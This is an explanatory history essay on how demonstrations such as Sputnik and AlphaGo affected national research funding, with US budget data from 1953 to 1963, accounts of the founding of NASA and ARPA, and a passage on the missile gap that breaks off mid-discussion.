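# How Sputnik, Japan's Fifth Generation project and AlphaGo changed national research priorities

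## How an event can change research policy, and how to tell whether it did

A country's research priorities are the fields to which its government gives money, people and institutions. They usually change slowly, through annual budgets, agency plans and expert committees. Sometimes a government changes course quickly, and politicians and historians attribute the change to one striking event, such as a rival's satellite, a rival's plan or a machine that beats a champion. Such accounts are problematic because people had often drafted part of the new research programme before the event.

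In 1958, less than a year after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US Congress passed the National Defense Education Act, which supported the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages and lent money to students. The Senate had already passed bills for federal funding of education during the three preceding Congresses, but all of them had failed in the House, according to a Senate history page reproduced by the online archive STS Infrastructures. Sputnik may have caused the Act, or it may have given supporters of federal aid a better argument for what they already wanted, and these two claims need different evidence.

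The same doubt applies to three well-known cases. On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. The United States then spent more on research and education and set up new agencies, including NASA. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan for computers that would reason by logic and handle ordinary language. American and European officials cited it when arguing for their own computing programmes. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, four games to one in Seoul. South Korea announced new research spending on artificial intelligence within days, and China published a national plan the next year.

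Sputnik was a working satellite that a rival state had built. The Fifth Generation project was a plan, with no machine to inspect. AlphaGo was a private company's Go program, developed without a rival government's backing. Sputnik and AlphaGo were demonstrations, public events that show, or seem to show, what a technology or a rival can do. A shock-driven programme is a government programme that begins, grows or speeds up in response to a demonstration or a rival's announcement.

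### Policy windows and focusing events

The most widely used account of sudden policy change comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* appeared in 1984. Kingdon studied the US federal government and described three "streams" that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of proposals, which specialists put forward, criticise and revise, often for years. The politics stream includes elections, changes of administration, the national mood and interest group campaigns. Major change becomes possible when the three meet, meaning that officials care about a problem, have a workable proposal and see a reason to adopt it. Kingdon called this short period a policy window.

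In Kingdon's account, solutions tend to be developed before a government turns to the problem, because attention moves on quickly while a proposal needs years to win acceptance. Cairney (2018), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, concludes that once officials have turned to a problem, it is too late to work out a new answer. This gives an advantage to policy entrepreneurs, the people or groups who already hold a proposal and use an event to win support for it. In Kingdon's words, they "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They need not have designed the solution for the problem of the day. Kingdon noted that people also promote solutions to keep a job or expand their unit, in a passage reprinted on *Garbage Can*, a University of Utah course page.

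Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate's education committee in 1957, fits the description closely. In the Senate Historical Office's *The National Defense Education Act* (1983), an oral history, McClure recalled writing a memorandum to the committee's chairman, Lister Hill, shortly after the launch. He had it put on top of Hill's messages, and Hill called the staff over within ten minutes of reaching the office. Quarrels over race, religion and federal control had blocked school aid for years, so McClure proposed attaching it to defence. He also invented the Act's name, which he called "God-awful", and asked how anyone could have attacked it. McClure was proud of his role and speaking twenty-five years later, but another witness supports the general picture. WHYY's *Why Sputnik’s signal still reverberates in U.S. classrooms* quotes Mary Jolley, who was working with Representative Carl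 Elliott on education hearings when the news came. Elliott told the group to hurry home because "This is our chance to do something."

Policy windows often open for predictable reasons. Cairney cites a quantitative study of Canadian politics in which elections were the most frequent cause. A focusing event, which is less predictable, is a sudden, widely noticed event that pushes an issue up the political agenda. Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they led to different kinds of politics. The 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over regulating oil-spill clean-ups. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had less concrete results, which Birkland connects with its less tangible effects and an already highly polarised political arena.

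Birkland's events caused visible harm or made people fear it, whereas Sputnik and AlphaGo injured nobody. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025), a study of reactions to ChatGPT, extends the idea to impressive feats and to launches that companies stage for attention. The extension seems reasonable, but a feat leaves no damage to count, as an oil spill does, so people have to argue about what the feat means.

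Kingdon's terms are so loose that, once a programme exists, a historian can nearly always find a problem, a proposal and a favourable mood that preceded it. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 articles from 2014 to 2022 that applied the framework, and they report a long-standing complaint that scholars use the same terms but define them differently. Kingdon also developed the scheme from policymaking in Washington. Cairney describes research on China in which advocates succeeded with a proposal that the bureaucracy could not handle routinely, the opposite of what Kingdon would predict. He also notes that governments can import a policy that another country has already worked out. A rival's programme can therefore both alarm officials and give them something to copy.

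Attention to an issue does not guarantee that a policy will be adopted. Signé (2026), in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, treats attention and adoption as separate questions, and the encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* warns that not every event works as a focusing event.

### Why an uninformative event can start a race

A race is a contest in which each side's pace depends on what it believes about the other's progress, and those beliefs can change greatly on little evidence. Sputnik proved that Soviet engineers had a rocket able to lift about 84 kilograms into orbit. It did not show how many such rockets the Soviet Union had or how accurately they could deliver a warhead. According to the teaching site DocsTeach's introduction to a White House memorandum of October 1957, the officials who met Eisenhower were worried by growing competition in high technology,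 not by any great Soviet scientific advance.

Wang (2015), comparing Presidents Eisenhower and Obama in *Sputnik Moments*, observes that the meaning of a shocking event is rarely obvious. The physicist Edward Teller called Sputnik a defeat "worse than Pearl Harbor" and wanted many more nuclear weapons, while more moderate scientists thought that the strategic balance had not changed and that the country should improve its science and education.

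Several things push the argument towards alarm. A public event reaches voters, legislators and allies at once, while a secret intelligence estimate containing much more information about the rival reaches only a few officials. The event shows the least the rival can do but not the most, so people who want a larger budget can guess high. Officials also face a greater penalty for underreacting, which may get them remembered for losing, than for overreacting, which wastes money. Politicians have their own motives too. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* reports, based on an aide's account, that Senator Lyndon Johnson began planning a public inquiry into American satellites and missiles on the night of the Sputnik launch, having seen an issue that could help both the nation and his own career.

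Once one side responds, the other may treat the response as a sign of intent. Their reactions to each other can then be enough to sustain a race, and formal models of races are used to study how such beliefs affect the care each competitor takes. A race can also start without a rival state. The South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* described South Korea's reaction to AlphaGo as a call to arms in an "AI race", although a company's program had won a game.

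### Four tests of what an event caused

Four questions help to separate what an event caused from what people used it to justify. Did the proposal exist in draft before the event? Did spending depart from its earlier trend afterward? Did officials name the event in documents of the time? Did similar events elsewhere lead to no change in policy? The answer to any one of these can mislead when used alone.

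What counts as an earlier draft depends on whether "the proposal" means an aim, a list of measures or the text of a law. Sources disagree about how much of the National Defense Education Act existed before Sputnik. The United States Senate's short biographical page, *Stewart E. McClure*, says McClure suggested that Congress repackage an education bill it was already considering. In the oral history, McClure recalled that the staff spent weeks after the launch collecting ideas from scientific societies, engineers and language teachers, and had a bill by January. He remembered the earlier effort as mainly about school construction and teachers' salaries. This account is much more detailed, and it suggests that the aim of federal aid was old and many of the pieces already existed, but the combination was new. Worry about international competition in education also predated the satellite. Bryn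 Mawr College's exhibition *Education in Crisis* displays a *Parents' Magazine* article on "The Coming International Brains Race" from November 1956.

A budget series shows whether funding rose after an event. The analyst needs several years of data on each side of the event, in constant prices and under one definition of the field, and has to compare the later years with the existing trend. The American fiscal year then ran from July to June, so Sputnik was launched three months into a year that already had a budget, and a full year's effect could not appear until the next one. An increase does not necessarily mean that a new programme was created. *Sputnik*, an article in a student research journal, recounts that the National Science Foundation immediately raised its funding for a physics-teaching project that was already under way.

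Documents from the time are better evidence of whether officials had the event in mind than later recollections, such as the economist Park Dae-keun's remark in the NZ Herald that South Korea had given AI little attention before the Go match. But a public mention of an event proves only that someone found it useful to mention. In January 2011 President Obama told Congress that "This is our generation's Sputnik moment". The phrase refers to an event said to reveal that a country has fallen behind a rival, but no launch had taken place. Obama was arguing for spending on clean energy, biomedical research and information technology, and had said in 2009, as Wang notes, that the energy problem would have no single Sputnik moment. Private memoranda and budget papers deserve more weight than speeches, and if they don't mention the event, that is strong evidence that it didn't matter.

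Comparing an event with similar ones guards against a bias in memory. People remember the demonstrations that led up to large programmes and forget the rest, so a list of famous cases will make demonstrations look powerful. Birkland's contrast between the oil spill and the nuclear accident shows how to correct for this. When several countries watch the same event, as they did with AlphaGo, their governments' responses can also be compared. Because events and countries differ and there are so few cases, these comparisons can weaken a causal claim more easily than they can establish one.

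The answers are most useful in combination. If a draft had been stuck for years and spending jumped after the event, the event probably changed when the government acted, and perhaps how much it spent, but not the basic idea. If a draft existed and spending continued along its planned path, officials used the event to justify what they were going to do anyway. The case for causation is strongest when a programme had no earlier draft, spending shows a clear break, and internal papers give the event as the reason.

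### How much of the money is new

New money is funding that a government had not budgeted or planned before the event. Announcements seldom separate it from funding that was already planned. GovInsider's *South Korea to spend $840 million on AI research* reported a pledge of 1 trillion won over five years, including support for a research centre that private companies were setting up. Readers cannot tell from such a total how much the government would have spent without the AlphaGo match.

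In an invented example, a rival demonstrates a machine, and a month later a government pledges 1 billion for the field over five years. Its budget plan from before the event already gave the field 100, 110, 120, 130 and 140 million in those years, a total of 600 million. According to the small print, the pledge includes that 600 million and another 100 million that the government expects companies to contribute.

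| Part of the pledge | Millions |
|---|---|
| Announced total | 1,000 |
| Less: spending in the earlier plan | −600 |
| Less: expected contributions from companies | −100 |
| New public money | 300 |

New public money is thus 30 percent of the headline figure. It adds 60 million a year to a planned average of 120 million, an increase of one half, which is substantial but far less than a reader would expect from a headline of a billion. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. An analyst who ignored the planned growth and held the first year's 100 million flat would subtract only 500 million, arrive at 400 million, and credit the event with 100 million that the government had already planned to spend.

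If 50 million of the 300 million came out of other laboratories' budgets, all 300 million is still new to this field, but total public research spending rises by only 250 million. Pledged money may not all be spent, so the calculation needs to be repeated once the accounts for the five years are available. The companies' 100 million should be counted separately, because the firms may already have planned to invest some of it.

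### Reliability, safety and underinvestment

Besides changing funding and speed, a shock may lead a hurried programme to neglect reliability or safety, which are separate matters. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it is meant to do in real use. Safety is how well it avoids serious harm, including when it fails or when someone misuses it. A rocket that often fails soon after lift-off is unreliable, but it may be fairly safe if the launch crew has cleared the area and can destroy it in flight. A missile that fires perfectly every time is reliable, but it is very dangerous if a false alarm can lead someone to launch it. AlphaGo's loss to Lee in their fourth game, after an unexpected move, was a lapse in reliability that had no bearing on safety, whereas a similar lapse in an aircraft's controls would also be a safety failure.

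A programme could be said to have underinvested in testing or safeguards if it gave them less money or test time than comparable programmes that had no shock, or less than its own engineers requested. Both standards have defects. Close comparisons are scarce, and engineers may ask for more than they need because they expect a cut. A written record of a refused request for tests, followed by the fault the tests were meant to find, would be persuasive. A failure without such a record is much weaker evidence, since new rockets and new software fail in unhurried programmes too.

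Absolute amounts can also mislead. A programme might spend 20 million of its 100 million budget on testing. If a shock then triples the total budget and testing rises to 30 million, testing gains 10 million but its share falls from 20 to 10 percent, while the engineers have far more to test. Time may be even scarcer than money, particularly under concurrency, which means developing, testing, producing and deploying a system at the same time to save years. A fault found late in such a programme is already in the units the factory has delivered.

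## The American response to Sputnik: money, agencies and secrecy, 1957 to 1961

### What the public could have known before the launch

The Soviet Union had not hidden its plan to launch a satellite. Both superpowers had promised to put one up during the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide earth science programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The Eisenhower Library lists among its papers a proposed National Academy of Sciences news release about the Soviet plans, dated 18 June 1957. In mid-July the British weekly *New Scientist* described the satellite's planned orbit, according to the magazine *Natural History*. In September Sergei Korolev, who led the Soviet rocket work, told a meeting of scientists that launches by both countries were imminent. The Soviet government had also announced in late August that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile and could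 now hit any region of the globe. A version of that missile, the R-7, carried Sputnik.

The US Army could probably have launched a satellite first. *Sputnik and the Race for Space*, a chapter of the 2024 book *Eisenhower for Our Time*, describes an army test on 20 September 1956 in which a Jupiter-C rocket rose 682 miles, high enough to release a satellite. Wernher von Braun, whose team built the rocket, had orders not to put a satellite in the nose cone. President Eisenhower's administration had assigned the satellite to the navy's Vanguard project, which was building a new rocket with no role as a weapon. This choice kept the satellite from interfering with missile work and let scientists share all the results, but it took longer. When Eisenhower asked about the army's claim on 8 October 1957, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told him that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited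 a satellite "a year or more ago".

Sputnik revealed a difference in priorities at least as much as in ability. The one real surprise was its weight, which Eisenhower admitted had astonished American scientists. Soviet engineers needed powerful rockets partly because they could not yet make their instruments small and light, but his advisers did not know that at the time.

### How alarmed to be

Eisenhower told reporters on 9 October that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota", and he took much the same line in private. On 8 October Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, had told the White House that the country could not change its research programme every time the Russians did something. On 10 October Eisenhower asked the National Security Council to stand firmly behind the existing satellite project. Quarles saw an advantage in the launch. According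 to a NASA history, no government had protested when Sputnik passed over its territory, which helped to establish that satellites could fly over other countries. American reconnaissance satellites would have to do the same. Eisenhower made one quiet concession on 8 October, when he asked for the army to prepare a Jupiter-C as a satellite launcher, although the order took a month to reach von Braun's arsenal.

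Members of Congress were far more alarmed. Senator Stuart Symington called the satellite further proof of Communist superiority in missiles and blamed budget cuts. Richard Russell, who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, said the Soviet Union now had "the ultimate weapon". Lyndon Johnson opened hearings on 25 November, and in January he told fellow Democrats that whoever won the race into space would have total control over the earth. Johnson and Symington were both possible presidential candidates in 1960. Symington had wanted the full committee to hold the hearings, but Johnson arranged for his own subcommittee to hold them.

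Scientists were divided. Bronk urged patience, but many whom the *New York Times* consulted said that the country could have launched first if officials had not withheld money. Elmer Hutchisson, the director of the American Institute of Physics, told colleagues that Sputnik gave them an "almost unprecedented opportunity" to influence public opinion (quoted in David Kaiser, *Booms, Busts, and the World of Ideas*, 2012).

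The public seems to have been calmer than the politicians. Gallup found that approval of Eisenhower fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November, but the economy was weakening and he had just sent troops to enforce school desegregation in Little Rock, Arkansas. The pollster Claude Robinson concluded that the drop had come in the summer and that Sputnik had not added to it. In Robinson's survey, 95 percent had heard of Sputnik, and 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Four in five believed that the United States was at least level with the Soviet Union or would soon catch up. Robinson collected some of his data after the first American satellite flew, which may have made people more confident. Even so, the results support the historian Yanek Mieczkowski's argument that politicians and journalists, not ordinary Americans, produced the crisis. Robert Divine,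 in an earlier history, approved of Eisenhower's restraint but faulted him for failing to reassure the country.

The answers about blame mattered more for policy, because people who were not frightened could still agree that schools needed money. When asked why the country lagged in missiles, 69 percent of respondents blamed science education and only 39 percent blamed a failure of leadership by Eisenhower.

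### The new offices and laws

The first new institution was a White House science adviser. On 15 October, at a meeting arranged before the launch, Eisenhower told the Science Advisory Committee of the Office of Defense Mobilization that Americans were alarmed and thinking about science, and that "perhaps this alarm could be turned to a collective result". The physicist Isidor Rabi proposed a presidential adviser. On 7 November Eisenhower announced on television that he had appointed James Killian, president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and he moved the committee into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee.

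After Sputnik, the existing committee gained direct access to the president. Rabi later recalled that American scientists had been unable to reach Roosevelt or Truman directly. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik*, in Physics Today, supports him with the example of the hydrogen bomb, which Truman decided to pursue without consulting the physicists. Killian, by contrast, attended meetings of the Cabinet and the National Security Council. His selection also affected policy by giving Edward Teller's opponents more influence. Wang stresses that Eisenhower picked a moderate over someone like Teller, and that the new advisers went on to press for a ban on nuclear tests and to question expensive weapons.

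The Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) was founded in February 1958. Defense Secretary Neil McElroy put all military space work under it, partly to stop the army, navy and air force from competing and partly because senators had begun to introduce their own space bills. Eisenhower blamed rivalry between the services for inflated weapons budgets, so ARPA also served his aim of curbing that rivalry, which had little to do with Sputnik. Later that year, a Defense Reorganization Act gave the secretary of defense more power over the services and created a director of research and engineering. After NASA took over civilian space work, ARPA kept missile defence, the detection of nuclear tests, rocket propulsion and new sources of electric power, according to the National Academies. It later funded early research that led to the internet, though this was not a reason for founding it.

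The creation of NASA is the strongest evidence that Sputnik had an effect. In early 1958 two senators proposed handing space to the Atomic Energy Commission, and two others proposed a new department of science and technology, but Eisenhower wanted neither. On 4 February he told Republican leaders that space should stay with the Defense Department, and when one of them supported a probe to the moon, he replied that the country had no enemy there. Killian and his committee changed his mind by arguing that military control would restrict research and make cooperation with other countries harder. On 5 March Killian recommended rebuilding an existing civilian body, the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had studied flight since 1915. Eisenhower sent a bill to Congress on 2 April. To speed its passage, he accepted a Space Council that Johnson wanted, though he did not want it himself.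 He signed the act creating NASA on 29 July.

In under six months, the president thus went from opposing a civilian agency to signing the law that created one, and the rival bills that forced a decision all came after the launch. But NASA took over the older committee's work, which made it possible to act so fast.

Accounts of the origin of the National Defense Education Act differ. The Senate clerk Stewart McClure dated the bill to the weeks after Sputnik's launch, but Marion Folsom, Eisenhower's secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that work began earlier. Amendments on desegregation had complicated the administration's bills to build classrooms in the two previous years. Folsom said that he and the president had therefore decided, before Sputnik, to emphasise mathematics and science teaching, though the satellite had been launched by the time he took a plan to the Cabinet.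 Both men had a stake in the events, and each credited his own side. Their accounts can both be true if the White House and the Senate staff were looking for a way around the same obstacle.

Eisenhower sent his proposal to Congress on 27 January 1958. It would have cost $1.6 billion over four years and included 10,000 scholarships a year. The House of Representatives removed the scholarships and moved their $120 million into student loans. The Senate voted for 23,000 scholarships but later agreed to drop them. Eisenhower, who had never been comfortable with the scholarships, signed the act on 2 September. Kaiser puts the resulting federal spending at about $1 billion.

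The largest spending request Eisenhower refused was for weapons. In autumn 1957, a secret report by an advisory panel urged him to spend an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year on defence. He agreed to about $2 billion and thought even that unnecessary.

The National Science Foundation, which pays for research and training mainly in universities, gained proportionally more than most agencies. Its appropriation rose from about $40 million in fiscal year 1958 to about $134 million in 1959. Natural History's *Fellow Traveler* reports that by 1968 the budget was twelve times its level before Sputnik. However, its research budget had already tripled between 1955 and 1957, from about $10 million to $31 million.

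### The federal research budget, year by year

The table below shows obligations, the sums agencies committed to spend, by fiscal year. The totals come from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal obligations for research and development, by type of R&D*, and the agency figures from an older National Science Foundation table, *Federal obligations for research and development, by character of work*. The figures exclude buildings and large facilities. Before 1959, the NASA column shows the obligations of its predecessor, the aeronautics committee. Fiscal year 1959 was the first that Congress budgeted after Sputnik.

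| Fiscal year | All research and development ($ millions) | Change on previous year | Defense Department | NASA or predecessor | National Science Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 1,920 | +1% | 1,477 | 48 | 2 |
| 1954 | 1,762 | −8% | 1,283 | 47 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,045 | +16% | 1,529 | 43 | 10 |
| 1956 | 2,988 | +46% | 2,269 | 50 | 16 |
| 1957 | 3,932 | +32% | 2,986 | 55 | 31 |
| 1958 | 4,570 | +16% | 3,403 | 77 | 34 |
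| 1959 | 6,694 | +46% | 5,162 | 262 | 60 |
| 1960 | 7,552 | +13% | 5,712 | 369 | 75 |
| 1961 | 9,059 | +20% | 6,574 | 777 | 84 |
| 1962 | 10,290 | +14% | 6,723 | 1,439 | 114 |
| 1963 | 12,495 | +21% | 7,286 | 2,857 | 154 |

Spending jumped in 1959, but it had risen by the same percentage in 1956, before anyone had launched a satellite. It nearly doubled between 1955 and 1957, and much of the money went to missiles. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* puts government spending on missiles at $3 million in 1953 and $1.4 billion in 1957.

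Estimates of the new money depend heavily on the baseline. Spending grew by about 17 percent a year from 1951 to 1957. At that rate it would have reached about $5.4 billion in 1959, which is $1.3 billion less than the actual figure. At the 1955 to 1957 rate of nearly 40 percent a year, it would have reached about $7.6 billion, or $0.9 billion more than the actual figure. The faster rate is a poor guide because a crash programme cannot keep growing that quickly. It is more reasonable to conclude that Sputnik restarted a rise that had begun to slow, and that it added roughly a billion dollars a year to the longer trend. Prices rose too slowly in these years to change that conclusion.

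More than four fifths of the $2.1 billion increase in 1959 went to the Defense Department. NASA received about 9 percent and the National Science Foundation's research a little over 1 percent. By contrast, NASA accounted for about 60 percent of the rise between 1961 and 1963, which followed President Kennedy's decision in May 1961 to send astronauts to the moon. Sputnik had led to NASA's creation, but Kennedy made the moon decision six weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin orbited the earth.

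Other official figures exaggerate the break. The National Science Foundation's older table omits the departments of agriculture and commerce from its 1958 total, which raises the apparent growth in 1959 from 46 to 51 percent. A budget table of actual payments, *Composition of Outlays for the Conduct of Research and Development*, shows the total doubling from $3.2 billion in 1958 to $6.4 billion in 1959. Payments normally lag behind commitments and change more smoothly, so the doubling probably means that officials began to count some weapons work as research. No such change appears in the table's footnotes, but the series is not enough on its own to support a claim about Sputnik.

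### A turning point, or a push to existing trends

Historians who see a turning point have evidence beyond the size of the budget. In Wang's account, Sputnik made national prestige a reason for the government to pay for science, alongside national security. Physicists could now defend research with no obvious use as something a great power ought to do, and Eisenhower's advisers made that argument for a $100 million, two-mile-long particle accelerator at Stanford. Eisenhower, a fiscal conservative, had thought that government should keep out of pure science, but in 1960 he told his science advisers that they had convinced him that "basic research is a federal responsibility". The spending figures fit this account. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular application in mind, took between 6 and 7 percent of federal research and development money in both 1953 and 1957. By 1961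 it took 9 percent of a total more than twice as large.

In an MIT lecture, Kaiser (2020) showed that the number of physics doctorates awarded each year levelled off in the 1950s, then climbed steeply soon after Sputnik. The education act paid for about 1,750 new graduate fellowships a year, when American universities were producing 2,500 doctorates a year in engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences. Kaiser calculates that this immediately raised the country's capacity to fund graduate students in those fields by 70 percent. The true figure must be somewhat lower, since the act also supported area studies.

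Those who think Sputnik sped up existing trends start with the Second World War. In the same lecture, Kaiser cited Paul Forman's finding that American funding for basic physics grew 25-fold in the fifteen years from the eve of the war, well before Sputnik. The armed forces and the Atomic Energy Commission supplied 96 percent of it in 1949 and 98 percent in 1954, although Congress had by then created the civilian National Science Foundation. In *Research and Relevant Knowledge*, a history of American research universities, Geiger likewise traces the pattern of postwar academic research to the wartime relationship between government and scientists. But he also dates a golden age of academic research from the years after Sputnik, so his history partly supports both sides.

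Kaiser most sharply criticises the claim that America was short of scientists. In 1955 Nicholas DeWitt, a Russian émigré at Harvard, published a long study of Soviet training, and another émigré, Alexander Korol of MIT, finished a second in 1957. The CIA secretly funded both men's research centres. By DeWitt's count, Soviet institutions were producing two to three times as many science and engineering graduates a year as American ones. He attached several warnings to this ratio, since Soviet and American degrees differed, standards varied and many Soviet students studied by post. Korol refused to print the two countries' figures side by side.

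By the time Sputnik went up, officials and newspapers had been repeating the "two to three times" figure for years without the warnings. Physicists took it up after the launch, and Hans Bethe, a former president of the American Physical Society, used it in radio talks without knowing where it came from. The figure was correct only for engineering, agriculture and health combined. Adding science and mathematics and leaving out agriculture and health cut the Soviet lead by a factor of ten. In physics, the field people worried about most, American universities were awarding twice as many degrees as Soviet ones. Anyone could have found this in DeWitt's tables, but lawmakers still used the supposed gap and the satellite to pass the education act.

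Kaiser compares what followed to a speculative bubble, in which excitement attracts investment and the investment creates more excitement. The number of institutions awarding doctorates in physics rose from 52 in 1950 to 78 in 1960 and 148 in 1970. Then the Vietnam War and budget cuts ended the boom. A mistaken belief that physicists were in short supply had helped to produce a surplus. In 1971, 1,053 physicists registered with the American Institute of Physics's placement service to compete for 53 jobs, and by 1980 the number of new doctorates had fallen 47 percent from its peak.

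Britain had a similar university system, yet in the decade after Sputnik its physics doctorates grew at exactly the same rate as doctorates in all fields. The satellite alone did not cause a rush to train physicists. The United States also had a rivalry with the Soviet Union, an organised physics profession and a Congress that was looking for an acceptable form of school aid.

Goldston (2008), in *The Sputnik fable*, objects to how scientists later told the story. In their version, the country neglected science, then recognised that it needed it, and science came to the rescue on its own. Goldston argues that this fable leaves scientists too easily discouraged by ordinary politics. The education act supports his argument, because it passed only after its supporters had bargained over scholarships and tied schooling to defence.

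The evidence suggests that Sputnik was a turning point for civilian institutions, but that most of the money followed existing trends. Without Sputnik, Eisenhower would probably not have agreed to a civilian space agency in 1958, and Killian would not have had an office in the White House. But military development made up about three quarters of federal research spending both before and after the launch, and missiles had been increasing that spending since the mid-1950s.

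### What the space spending returned

Later politicians have often cited the space race as proof that public research makes a country richer. *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) tested this claim for American manufacturing. Comparing places with and without NASA contracts could mislead, because NASA may have given contracts to firms in places that were going to grow anyway. Kantor and Whalley therefore used the competition between American and Soviet space technology to isolate spending that reached a place because of the rivalry and not because of the place's own prospects. The study covers 1947 to 1992, according to the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*.

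Research by NASA contractors increased output, employment and investment in industries related to space. Workers moved to where the contracts were, but not enough for losses elsewhere to cancel out the local gains. Kantor and Whalley found "only modest" economic effects overall, though in a first version they had called the effects "meaningful" (Kantor and Whalley, 2023). Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, summarises the final result as limited evidence that the spending led to growth across the country.

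The study measures manufacturing growth, not the value of the scientific knowledge, national prestige or military uses that people argued about in 1958. It therefore provides little evidence against the original decision to create NASA, but it weakens the economic argument that others later built on the space race, including President Obama's promise in 2011 that research spending would create countless jobs.

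### Secrecy and openness

The best evidence against the public alarm was secret. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing the Soviet Union from 70,000 feet since 1956. Eisenhower knew from the pictures that Soviet long-range missiles were still in early testing and that nobody was preparing to deploy them. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, advised him to tell the public that such photography was possible. Eisenhower refused because he did not want to endanger the flights, and later wrote that he could not reveal secrets that would have reassured people. Robert Hotz, the editor of *Aviation Week*, wrote that Americans had a right to know how the two countries compared, and that such decisions did not belong to a clique of leaders "in an ivory tower or on a golf course".

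John Moss, a California Democrat and critic of government secrecy, was another policy entrepreneur whose cause predated Sputnik. Since 1955 he had chaired a House subcommittee on government information, which collected complaints from journalists and scientists. In 1958 the subcommittee reported that excessive classification had slowed American research and helped the Soviet Union reach space first. That August, Congress amended an old law on departmental records that agencies had been citing as authority to withhold information.

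The argument was a weak explanation of why America came second. The army had a suitable rocket in 1956 but had orders not to use it. Those orders came partly from a wish for openness, because launching a satellite on a military missile would have entangled a scientific project with weapons secrets. Quarles told the National Security Council that the separate programme had taken longer but had let the United States be "very open and above-board".

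Sputnik also led the United States to loosen its rules on sharing atomic secrets with allies. Since 1946 American law had severely limited what the United States could tell even Britain, its wartime partner in building the bomb. British governments had long wanted this changed, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan saw his chance after the launch. He met Eisenhower in Washington in late October 1957, and Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to amend the law. In July 1958 Congress allowed the sharing of weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress of their own, a condition only Britain then met. The two governments signed an agreement the next day. British and American weapons designers could now compare their work, but the public in both countries learned no more than before.

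NASA brought the clearest gain in openness. The 1958 act required the agency to provide "the widest practicable and appropriate dissemination of information" about its activities and results, but left military space work to the Defense Department. Openness also helped the United States compete for prestige. American television showed Alan Shepard's flight live in May 1961, whereas the Soviet Union had announced Gagarin's flight only once he was in orbit. But openness was politically risky, as the administration had learned in December 1957, when reporters watched a Vanguard rocket explode on its launch pad.

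Military space work, by contrast, became more secret. The air force had been developing a reconnaissance satellite before Sputnik, and newspapers had discussed the idea. Early in 1958 Eisenhower approved a separate covert project, Corona, and the government invented a scientific cover story for it. In September 1961 the Defense Department and the CIA set up the National Reconnaissance Office to run spy satellites jointly. A Defense Department directive of March 1962 ended advance announcements of military launches and the public use of the projects' names.

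Sputnik was only one cause of the secrecy around American spy satellites. It had helped to establish that satellites could pass over other countries, and the money that followed it paid for more of them. But the strictest rules came after May 1960, when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 and the American government was caught lying about the flight. Officials stopped mentioning spy satellites because they feared that boasting about them would push Soviet leaders to object to the satellites or even attack them. The United States did not acknowledge the National Reconnaissance Office until 1992.

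## The missile gap and the reliability of hurried rockets and missiles, 1957 to 1967

Sputnik was launched on a version of a long-range missile, and for the next four years many Americans mistakenly believed in a "missile gap", a large and growing Soviet lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs). Because of this belief, American engineers had to work to a deadline, which they could meet only by building missiles and bases before anyone had finished testing the designs.

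### The Gaither report

On 7 November 1957, four days after the launch of the second Sputnik, a panel delivered a secret report urging Eisenhower to spend billions more on defence. Historians usually call it the Gaither report, after H. Rowan Gaither, the panel's first head. The National Security Council had ordered the study on 4 April, before either Sputnik was launched, as one of several on shelters and civil defence, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* explains that Eisenhower wanted a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians.

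The Security Resources Panel's *Report to the President* (1957) went well beyond that assignment. It warned that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy on the ground the bombers of the Strategic Air Command, the air force's nuclear strike force. It recommended protecting the bombers and increasing the planned initial force of ICBMs from 80 to 600 and of shorter-range missiles from 60 to 240. These and related measures would cost $19 billion over five years. Fallout shelters and other protection for the population, the original subject of the study, came second in priority and would cost another $25 billion. The defence budget was then $38 billion a year.

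The members admitted that the country had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities and asked for better intelligence, but they called the risk of failing to act at once unacceptable.

Eisenhower's response was cooler. He told the council that it must avoid both panic and complacency, and that Sputnik had perhaps been helpful, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 343d Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957). He also said it would be interesting to see how long the morning's discussion stayed secret. Six weeks later the *Washington Post* published most of the recommendations. The public learned that a panel of eminent people thought the country was in danger, but could not check the evidence.

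### Where the forecasts came from

That November the intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 operational ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash programme. The United States planned to have 65 by 1961. The journalist Fred Kaplan recounts the odd history of the 500 figure in a chapter that Bird and Bird reprinted in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA collection on the missile gap.

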